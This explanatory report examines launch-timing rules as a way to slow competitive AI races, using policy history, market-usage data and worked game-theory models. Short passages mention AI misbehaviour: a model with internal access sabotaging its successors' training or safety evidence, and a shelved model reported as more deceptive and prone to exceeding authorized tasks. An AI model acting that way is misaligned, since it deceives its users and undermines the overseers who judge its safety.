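# Regulatory deadlines and other launch-timing rules as a brake on AI races

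## Why AI developers rush to launch, and the rules proposed in response

A launch-timing rule fixes or limits when, or how widely, a company may launch an AI model (make it available to outside customers). Proponents worry that developers cut safety work short to launch before their rivals, and hope to weaken that motive by making an early launch less valuable. The main designs are common filing deadlines with a shared approval date, waiting periods, staged approval and timed disclosure. Each is meant to change what a developer gains by launching early, while leaving it free to keep developing AI.

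### Frontier models, safety testing and launch

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so it stops being one when better models appear. Few companies build them. In a 2026 report on a US executive order, Newsday named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs". When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat programs. The models can now browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and take long series of actions on their own, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing a new version of the policy, and each new ability has brought new risks.

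Safety testers measure a model's dangerous capabilities before launch, for instance whether it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. They also look for deception or sabotage in its behavior. In red-teaming, they attack the safeguards around it, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), to find out whether a determined user could get past them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company reports its test results and safeguards together and explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Six large technology companies accepted a similar list in a White House accord of September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord covers cyber, biological and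 chemical risks and calls for an independent outside auditor.

Much of this work is slow. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, though they are not enough to show that it is high either. The company therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A tight schedule also affects which tests get done. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones.

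A rule about launch dates does not cover internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it, and some risks begin at that stage. For example, Anthropic describes the risk that a model with wide access inside an AI company might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

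### Two firms that would both rather wait

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York state legislator Alex Bores uses two hypothetical companies to explain the pressure to launch. Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three, launches first and takes market share from A. Company A then tests its next model for three months, the one after that for two, and the one after that for one.

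This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Suppose both would prefer that each test for six months, because the products would be better and they would share the market evenly. If B keeps to six months, Company A can still win some of B's customers by giving up a week of testing and launching a week early. B can make the same calculation. Whatever launch date the two have in mind, each does better by launching slightly before it, so the date keeps moving earlier. It stops moving only when the product is so unfinished that a company would do as well to let its rival launch first and follow later with something better.

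Preemption means launching earlier than a firm would otherwise choose, so that a rival does not launch first. Firms do this to gain the first-mover advantage, the extra payoff from launching before rivals when product quality is equal. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the race formally and attributes that advantage to the cost of switching products, to outside programmers who build on whichever model arrives first, and to reputation. In the model, both firms would like to wait longer, but neither can credibly promise to, because the other could profit by going ahead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calls this premature deployment, driven by first-mover advantages, a "race to the bottom."

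The pressure to launch quickly depends on the lead, which is how far ahead in time one developer is of the next. A company with a one-year lead can test for six months and still launch first, which a company with a three-week lead can't do.

Even a company with no rivals might test too little and launch too soon, because a dangerous model can hurt people who never bought it and its developer does not bear all of the consequences. Launch-timing rules target the extra haste that rivalry causes.

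### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic has set out this reasoning in its Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023, the policy used "if-then" commitments, which required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model crossed a given capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the protections were not ready.

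On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

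The old commitment was weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the institute GovAI. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company has left its existing safeguards in place, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. By July, the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its formal commitments do not cover.

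Under those formal commitments, Anthropic would still delay development and deployment in two situations involving models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. These are roughly the circumstances in which Company A could take its six months without losing out to Company B, either because it has a long lead or because Company B is being careful too.

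The case shows how a developer reasons about rivals, but it is not an example of a rushed launch, because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company also gave other reasons, including the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet without government help. The old commitment covered training as well as launch, and Anthropic worried about falling behind in general, which a rule about launch dates would only partly address.

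### The argument in five premises

The case for launch-timing rules rests on five premises.

1. Launching first pays. A developer that launches before its rivals gains customers, data or investment that it would not have gained by launching an equally good product alongside them or after them.
2. The payoff makes firms launch before they otherwise would. This does not follow from premise 1. Being first might pay well and still change nothing, if developers would have launched on the same day for other reasons, such as a need for revenue.
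3. A rule can remove the payoff without stopping development.
4. Firms will spend the time gained on making the product safer. They could also spend it on making the product more capable or cheaper, or on starting the next one.
5. The race will not simply move elsewhere, for example into internal use or to countries where the rule does not apply.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, a rule can remove the reward for speed. Concluding that products would also be safer requires premise 4, because a developer with no reason to hurry may still have no reason to test. Premise 5 must also hold for the gain in safety to last.

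### Four designs

Under a common deadline, everyone who files by a certain date counts as having filed at the same moment. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes the fullest version for AI, which follows a yearly calendar. The regulator would treat all models submitted by June 30 as arriving at the same time, and on December 31 it would approve for commercial use those that passed its tests. It would take later submissions in the order they came. Almost by definition, this removes the reward for filing sooner among developers who meet the deadline. The design therefore depends most on premise 4, because it works only if a developer that gains nothing by filing in March uses the months until June for safety work, and not just to build a stronger model.

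A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass between a set event, such as filing, and launch. A minimum interval is a similar rule that requires a gap between one frontier launch and the next. The United States came close to a waiting period in June 2026 with an executive order. Under the order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But the arrangement is voluntary, and release does not depend on government approval, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

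A mandatory scheme that looks like a licence can also be a waiting period in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a launch, whatever it found, and developers could release a model once a deadline passed, even if the evaluation was unfinished.

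Waiting periods depend most on premise 3. Delaying every launch by the same amount does not change their order, so the reward for launching first may become a reward for filing first. Premise 4 is also weaker if the rule bars developers from changing a model while it is under review.

Under staged approval, a developer gets permission to add users or uses in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, places staged access between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone at once. The design depends most on premise 1 and on where the payoff comes from. A small first stage postpones most of the payoff if it comes from serving millions of customers, but may deliver all of it if it comes from being first to reach a few important ones.

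Timed disclosure is a duty to give specified information to regulators, rivals or the public by a deadline. Williams and Freund mention one example in law, the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to publish a discussion of any model in internal use within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Disclosure leaves the launch date to the developer and works by changing what others know, so it depends most on premise 2, the link between the payoff and the haste. Developers who rush because they overestimate how close their rivals are might slow down on learning the facts, but if the rivals really are close, disclosure gives developers a reason to hurry.

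Premise 5 matters to all of these designs. Timed disclosure can cover models in internal use, but only by requiring the developer to report on them. The other designs, as defined here, take effect at launch.

### Pauses and standards without dates

*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, describes a pause that would temporarily halt improvements in frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. During the pause, companies could keep selling their existing models but could not build better ones. A launch-timing rule does nearly the reverse, since it lets companies keep building better models but governs when customers get them.

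Some proposals limit both development and launch timing. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* limits development by having the regulator cap the size of training runs. The regulator raises the cap on January 1 and postpones the next increase if no model of the new size passes. A government could adopt the paper's launch-timing rules, a June 30 filing date and a December 31 approval date, without the cap.

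A safety standard with no date attached sets conditions that a model or its developer must meet at launch, but not when the launch can happen. New York's RAISE Act is an example, at least as its sponsor, Bores, described it before the governor signed it. It would require companies that spend over $100 million on training the most capable models to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose critical safety incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests find would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state's attorney general could sue companies that failed to comply. The White House accord of September 2026 also sets no launch dates, and it creates no legal duties. A binding standard may well delay a launch, because meeting it takes time. But the developer that meets it first can still launch first, so the standard limits how much testing a company can skip but does not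 reduce the reward for launching first.

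## How much launching first is worth

Premise 1 is that launching first gives a developer an advantage, and premise 2 is that this advantage makes developers launch sooner than they otherwise would. There are decent data on premise 1, though mostly from one part of the AI market. Premise 2 is harder to check because outsiders can't observe when a company would have launched without rivals. Some of the best evidence on premise 2 comes from biology.

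### What a launch adds to having the best model

A developer may be ahead because it has the best model, or because it was the first to offer customers a model of a given quality. Often both are true, but a launch-timing rule can remove only the advantage of launching first.

Data from users are the clearest example of such a gain. According to Choi and colleagues, people's prompts, corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, which brings in more users and so more data. The data are most useful for rare or specialized requests, which a developer can't easily anticipate. The Interconnects newsletter post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that some developers will train models directly on user feedback, which would make early access to customers more valuable. But the economists Hagiu and Wright, whom Choi and colleagues cite, argue that the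 effect is weaker when rivals can get the same data, or when extra data soon stop helping.

Switching costs also start at launch. An AI assistant that has learned a person's habits is a nuisance to replace, and a company that has built software around one model has to adapt and retest it for another. Being the first to offer something new also brings attention, but a developer can impress investors with test results before launch, and it can damage its reputation by launching something bad.

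Other advantages don't require a launch. A developer can use a better model internally to speed up work on the next one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers among the usual benefits of being first. Such access depends more on money and technical progress than on a launch date, although revenue from an early launch can help pay for it.

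### Reasons to expect a small advantage

Askell and colleagues also warned that a first-mover advantage in AI might not exist. Companies that enter a market later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until regulations are clearer. Some researchers have argued that in other industries these benefits often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

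Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article that is mainly about competition between the United States and China, though part of its argument applies to companies. They write that AI products have few network effects: a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because other people use it. Without such effects, an early leader has a harder time keeping its customers. They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides and that developers may yet find lasting ways to stand out.

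They also argue that rivals copy AI advances quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals can also use distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has documented distillation of its models by three Chinese companies, involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

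Both kinds of copying are easier once a model is on the market. Launching early therefore helps a developer's rivals, which offsets some of what the developer gains in customers and data.

Rivals can also learn about safety from a launch. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies whose technologies carry similar risks may each wait, hoping the other will launch and find out whether the technology is safe. If tests before launch are not very informative, competition can produce fewer early launches than the companies would choose if they acted together, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

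Arbel and Tokson discuss one way a company might gain a lasting lead, by building an AI system good enough to improve itself, but they expect limits on hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. Such a lead would come from the system's capability, so a company could have it without launching anything.

### How long leads last

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked which model scored highest on an index of eight benchmarks, or standard tests. Two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, each held first place for roughly a year. From about April 2024 the lead passed between developers more often, and recent leads have been smaller.

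The gap between US and Chinese models has also narrowed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models. The best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure.

Analysts often measure a lead in months by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through a service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI has also put the average gap at three months, using its own index.

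Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private figure may be more accurate. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of the field.

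On any one of these measures, the gap is an upper limit on the lead that matters for launch decisions, because the leader's nearest rival can't be further behind than the best open-weight model. That rival is usually another closed model.

A shorter lead makes a launch worth less in total, but a delay then uses up a larger share of that value. Suppose a developer would have the best model on the market for a year if it launched today. Six more weeks of safety testing would take up about 12% of that time. If its lead were only three months, the same six weeks would take up about 46%. So even if Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals catch up quickly, a developer may still feel strong pressure to launch now.

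### What happens to customers after a launch

Much of the public data on customers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily usage there around three model launches in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped, then leveled off within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced the company's own previous model, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to add usage without taking it from competitors.

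If most launches work like this, a rival's early launch harms a developer less than the story of Company A and Company B implies. But three launches are a small sample, and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free, with limits on how much each developer could use it.

Demirer and colleagues extended this work to the whole of 2025 and added data from firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service. On OpenRouter, the top model typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them was out yet.

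The companies' positions changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's rose to just above 40% by midyear. In late August, Elon Musk's xAI took substantial share from both with a coding model, which it gave away for a time. In this market, at least, launching first does not keep customers for long.

Individual customers switch models less often than the rankings change. On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their usage on one of them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenRouter data up to April 2026, with only 35.8% of applications using two or more models in the latest month.

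Lower prices also attract fewer customers than one might expect. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter usage in December 2025. Customers may be loyal to established brands, which would support premise 1. Or the tests may miss real differences in quality, in which case customers are choosing the better product rather than the earlier one.

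### Early users who stay

The most direct evidence that timing matters comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. They grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and counted how many were active in later months.

Most users left quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using the model in the fifth month. A much smaller share of later users stayed that long. For OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, only users who started in July 2024, its launch month, stayed in large numbers.

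Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Cinderella 'Glass Slipper' effect". They suggest that a new model is sometimes the first to do a particular job well enough and cheaply enough. Users who had been waiting for such a model build their systems around it and then have little reason to switch, even when newer models appear.

The 40% figure does not measure first-mover advantage as defined here, because the study does not compare equally good models launched at different times. People who try a model in its first month may also differ from those who come later. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* describes later users as more often casual experimenters, or people whose needs another product already meets. Such users might leave early no matter when the model launched. And the June users of Gemini 2.5 Pro were not its first, since Google had released an experimental version in March.

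The figure may also understate loyalty, because it counts people who stay with a model, not with a company. A customer who moves from one Claude model to the next counts as lost. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly take usage from older Sonnet models, which suggests that such moves are common. If so, a company that wins a customer early may keep benefiting after the customer stops using the first model.

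Launching a model did not always win loyal users. No group of users stayed in large numbers with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute to users never seeing either model as the best option for a valuable job. This should discourage developers from launching models before they are good enough to be useful. It does much less to protect safety testing, because a customer whose software finally works may never notice that the developer skipped a month of tests for rare but dangerous behavior.

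These data cover only part of the market. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and its customers are mostly young software companies. Azure's customers are probably more established, but Azure offered only some of the leading models. Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or similar apps directly. Habit and saved conversations may make switching harder for them, so the advantage from launching first could be larger there.

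### Order of entry in medicines

Medicines have a longer record, because several companies often launch similar drugs years apart. In *Pharma's First-to-Market Advantage* (2014), Cha and Yu of the consulting firm McKinsey compared drugs in more than 100 classes. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug's market share was on average about six percentage points higher than an equal split of the market would have given it.

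Quality can outweigh the advantage of launching first. In a 1977 study of two prescription drug markets, Bond and Lean, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, found that the first drug kept a lasting lead over similar products, even cheaper or heavily promoted ones, but that later drugs with a real medical benefit could win substantial sales. The ulcer drug Zantac, for example, reached the US market in 1983, six years after its rival Tagamet, and overtook it despite a higher price, as Berndt and colleagues describe in *Information, Marketing, and Pricing in the U.S. Antiulcer Drug Market* (1995).

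The six-point figure does not carry over to AI. A drug can stay on the market for decades with the same formula, whereas an AI model usually has a successor within months, so customers have less time to form habits around one model than doctors have with a drug. The finding that being first matters most when the products are otherwise much alike may still apply. Demirer and colleagues report that leading AI models have become more alike since 2024.

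### Whether the reward causes haste

Usage data can't settle premise 2. Two studies by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein come closer, though they are about structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams may work on the same protein at once, and the first to publish is supposed to get most of the credit.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked whether this competition makes the work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each protein structure's quality, such as its level of detail and its fit to the experimental data. They estimated how much attention each structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures drew more competition, and teams finished them faster but with lower quality.

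To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked separately at structural genomics groups, whose funding depends less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups. This suggests that at least part of the loss in quality came from the race rather than the difficulty of the work.

Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* (2025) measures what a team loses when another beats it. Teams send their structures to the archive before publication, and the archive keeps them confidential for a time, so Hill and Stein could find cases where two teams had independently finished the same structure. The beaten team's paper was 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received about 20% fewer citations. This loss is real but far from total, and some journals now protect authors in this position. The structural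 biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a larger penalty.

If these results apply to AI, premise 2 does not require a huge prize, because a modest reward may be enough to make people rush, especially if they overestimate it. In some cases in Choi and colleagues' model, each company launches early only because it expects the other to.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because anyone can check the quality of a protein structure in the archive, but there is no comparable public measure of how carefully a developer tested a model. An AI company also has less to lose from rushing because it can correct some problems after launch, but more to lose because it faces lawsuits and angry customers if a product goes badly wrong.

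One recent case seems to count against premise 2. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI gave up this launch while competing closely with Anthropic and Google.

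So competitive pressure does not always lead a company to release a model, but it is hard to say how much more the case shows. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than a whole product generation. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a model with a danger that customers would not notice and no replacement nearly ready.

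The case also can't show what OpenAI would have done without rivals. The company might have tested GPT-6.2 for longer too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. That is some evidence of restraint, but premise 2 is about how much longer a developer would wait if launching second put it at no disadvantage. A company can become stricter and still launch sooner than it would like.

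## A model of the launch race, with numbers

Company A and Company B keep moving their launches earlier until each would do just as well to let the other go first. With some assumptions about how quickly a product improves and how much of the market the first firm takes, one can calculate where that point lies and, more importantly for policy, how much of the reward for launching first a rule must remove to stop the rush. The two main models below assume premise 1, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates from data on AI companies. The models lead to different conclusions about whether removing only part of the reward is enough.

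### Two firms, one launch each

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how the threat of a rival going first affects two firms that are deciding when to adopt an invention. Qi applied their approach to AI in a preliminary preprint of March 2026. Two identical firms start developing a model at time zero, and each launches once. A firm that launches at time t earns:

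payoff = exp(−rt) × product value × market share

The first term discounts later income at rate r. Product value rises with development time, but at a decreasing rate. The first firm to launch gets a share a of the market, where a is more than half, and the second gets the rest. If they launch at the same time, they split it evenly.

In Qi's example, product value equals quality, which is 1 − exp(−t) at time t. Quality starts at zero, passes one half at about t = 0.7 and approaches one. The discount rate is 0.1 and the first firm's share is 0.7. If 0.1 means 10% a year, one unit of time is a year. AI models get successors much faster than that, so the dates are more useful for comparison with each other than as forecasts.

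A firm with no rival waits to launch until the extra quality from more development no longer makes up for the delay in income. That happens at time 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91 and the product is worth 0.715 after discounting.

Now suppose two firms both plan to launch at 2.40. Each would get half the market and earn 0.358. But a firm that launched a moment earlier would get 70% of the market and earn 0.50. Neither can count on the other to wait, so both move their launch dates earlier.

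It stops moving because losing the race is not worthless. Once a rival has launched, the second firm's share is fixed at 30% and it has no more reason to hurry. It can develop its product until 2.40 and earn 0.3 × 0.715, or 0.215. Going first is worthwhile only if it brings in at least as much:

0.7 × exp(−0.1t) × (1 − exp(−t)) = 0.215

The solution is t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Each firm gets 0.215, which is 40% less than if both had waited. The winner gets a larger share of the market but has a much worse product to sell, and the two effects cancel out. Fudenberg and Tirole also found equal payoffs in their two-firm model, though not in general with more firms.

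Qi's claim that both firms launch at 0.38 does not follow from the equation. If both launched then, they would split the market and earn about 0.153 each, so either would earn more by waiting. In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) describe Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption outcome as one firm adopting early and the other adopting later.

The equation predicts a gap between launches, but Qi treats a cluster of releases in November 2025, when four leading developers launched models within about two weeks, as confirmation of the theory. The gap also makes the race less damaging, because only one firm launches a poor product. Qi measures social welfare as the value of the products minus the harm they do, and puts it at −0.587 when both firms launch at 0.38. If the second firm waits until 2.40, the same formula gives about +0.06.

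### How much of the reward a rule must remove

A launch-timing rule can be seen as an attempt to push the first firm's share down toward one half. The table shows what happens as the share falls. The figures for shares of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.51 are this report's own calculations from Qi's equation, with everything else unchanged. The last column uses the example's formula for harm, (1 − quality) squared.

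| First firm's share | Time of first launch | Quality at launch | Harm from that launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 (no advantage) | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Best date for society | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Partly reducing the first firm's advantage delays launch only a little. Cutting its share from 0.70 to 0.60 halves its edge over an even split but closes only about 15% of the gap between the launch date of 0.38 and the socially best date of 2.64. A share of 0.51 closes 57% of the gap, and removing the advantage entirely closes 89%.

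Small advantages can make the launch much earlier because the value of waiting levels off near 2.40. A firm that launches at 1.67 instead of 2.40 loses only about 4% of its discounted value. Having 51% of the market instead of 49% is also worth about 4%, so that difference is enough to bring the launch forward by 0.7.

The harm column is more encouraging, since going from 0.70 to 0.60 roughly halves the harm. The formula gives this result because it assumes that early development fixes the worst problems. If that assumption is right, a partial rule is worth having even though it delays launches only slightly. But the time column is a better measure of the rule's value if the most important dangers show up only in long, late tests.

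The example also makes launch-timing rules look better than they should in one respect. A firm with no rival launches at 2.40, almost as late as would be best for society, even though it ignores harm to others. It waits because a better product earns more and, in this model, is also safer. Almost all of the welfare loss therefore comes from the race rather than from firms ignoring the harm they cause.

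This is why a tax on harm does less than one might expect. In Qi's calculation, a tax equal to the harm moves the launch only from 0.38 to 0.78, because each firm still wants to go first. A minimum quality standard of about 0.93 moves it all the way to 2.64. But the two firms are identical, so neither can meet the standard before the other. (Qi also argues that mandatory delays can backfire and that a large first-mover advantage discourages staged release.)

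### A head start of a day or a year

In Qi's model, a firm that launches one day ahead gets the same 70% of the market as a firm that launches a year ahead. That share seems too large for a one-day lead, and the result that partial rules gain little time depends on this assumption.

In one of their examples, Smirnov and Wait instead assume that the first firm's share starts at one half and grows with its lead, so that a lead of 0.1 gives it about 52% and a lead of 1 gives it about 70%. In a separate calculation for this report, putting this share into Qi's example changes the outcome. From about t = 0.98 onward, a firm whose rival has just launched would launch immediately to avoid losing more customers. A firm that jumped ahead would therefore gain nothing, and waiting together until 2.40 becomes a stable outcome. Rushing also remains possible if each firm expects the other to rush. Fudenberg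 and Tirole likewise found that firms can adopt together and late when the gain from preemption is small enough.

It is not clear which assumption suits AI better. The OpenRouter users who stayed with the first model that solved their problem fit the assumption that the reward depends on launch order. The rapid turnover among top models suggests that a short lead is worth little. Much also depends on whether the rival has a model ready, because a rival whose launch is months away can't respond at once.

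The other problem is that market share in Qi's model depends only on who launches first, not on whose product is better. The second firm launches with a quality of 0.91, against the first firm's 0.32, but gets only 30% of the market. Like the doctors who switched from Tagamet to Zantac, buyers of AI models do not seem that loyal to the first product.

*Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can keep improving a product before selling it to buyers who care about quality. If selling different products is profitable enough, one firm enters early with a basic product, and the other enters later with a better one and earns more. The early firm then launches at the time that suits it best, rather than rushing to beat its rival. In the paper's worked example, this requires buyers who differ enough in how much they value quality. Otherwise the firms race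 as before.

If part of the AI market works this way, some early launches of modest products are not attempts to preempt rivals, so a rule that removed the reward for being first would not delay them.

### Skipping a test, or waiting for the result

Choi and colleagues model uncertainty about safety and leave out gradual improvement. Each of two firms has a product that may be dangerous. A firm can launch in the first of two periods, or use that period for beta testing (trial use before general release) and decide in the second whether to launch. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. A dangerous product causes a catastrophe, after which the firm pays a liability and withdraws it. Testing never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a danger. If a firm launches alone in the first period and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half the market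 when its rival enters.

Suppose testing is perfect, the two products are either both safe or both dangerous, the two periods count equally, the liability is 1, and the chance of danger is 55%. The firm then loses 0.10 on average by launching without a test, because it has a 45% chance of gaining 1 and a 55% chance of losing 1. It could have learned from the test anything it learns from the launch.

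The only reason to launch early is to have a larger share later. This matters if both products are safe, which has a 45% chance. If the first mover's share is 0.8, it gets 30 percentage points more than an even split, so its expected gain is 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135. The gain is 0.09 at a share of 0.7 and 0.045 at 0.6.

The next table shows what one firm earns in each situation, calculated with the paper's formulas. If both firms wait, each earns 0.225, whatever the first mover's share is.

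| First mover's share | Launches early, rival waits | Both launch early | Waits, rival launches early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.175 | 0.090 | Both rush |
| 0.7 | 0.215 | 0.175 | 0.135 | Both rush or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.180 | Both wait |

At 0.8, a firm does better by launching early whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore launch early and earn 0.175 each, although they would have earned 0.225 each if both had waited. At 0.6, a firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does.

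At 0.7, each firm should do what it expects its rival to do. When a firm rushes because it expects its rival to rush, Choi and colleagues attribute this to "fear of missing out". A firm that rushes has a smaller expected loss if its rival rushes too, because they divide the market and therefore the loss. In this range, about 0.61 to 0.72 in the example, a rule might work without changing the reward, by convincing each firm that the other will wait.

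In Choi and colleagues' model, cutting the share from 0.8 to 0.6 ends the rush completely, whereas in Qi's table a share of 0.6 still produces a very early launch. The main reason is that Choi and colleagues' firms must either do the whole test or skip it, and skipping it lowers their payoff by 0.10, which a small prize does not make up for. Qi's firms can move their launch earlier in small steps, losing almost nothing with each one.

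Real developers face both kinds of choice, since they can cancel a long laboratory trial or shorten red-teaming by a few days. A rule that only partly reduces the reward for launching first seems more likely to stop them from cancelling the trial than from gradually trimming red-teaming.

Two other changes to the example have similar effects. If the risks of the two products were unrelated, the products would be less likely to both be safe and competing later. The gain from rushing at a share of 0.8 would fall from 0.135 to about 0.061, and waiting would become a stable outcome. Choi and colleagues conclude that AI companies building on similar technology are more prone to a race to the bottom. If the liability were 1.4 instead of 1, both firms would wait even at a share of 0.8. Making developers pay more for the harm they cause can therefore partly substitute for a launch-timing rule.

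### When firms wait too long

The model also covers the opposite failure, in which each firm waits for the other to launch. Suppose that tests detect only 80% of dangerous products, the chance of danger is 59% and the first mover's share is 0.6, with the other numbers as before. By the paper's formulas, each firm would earn 0.115 if both launched early and 0.099 if both waited. If only one launched early, it would earn 0.066, while the firm that waited would learn for certain whether its own product was safe and earn 0.164. Each firm therefore earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn less than if both had launched early.

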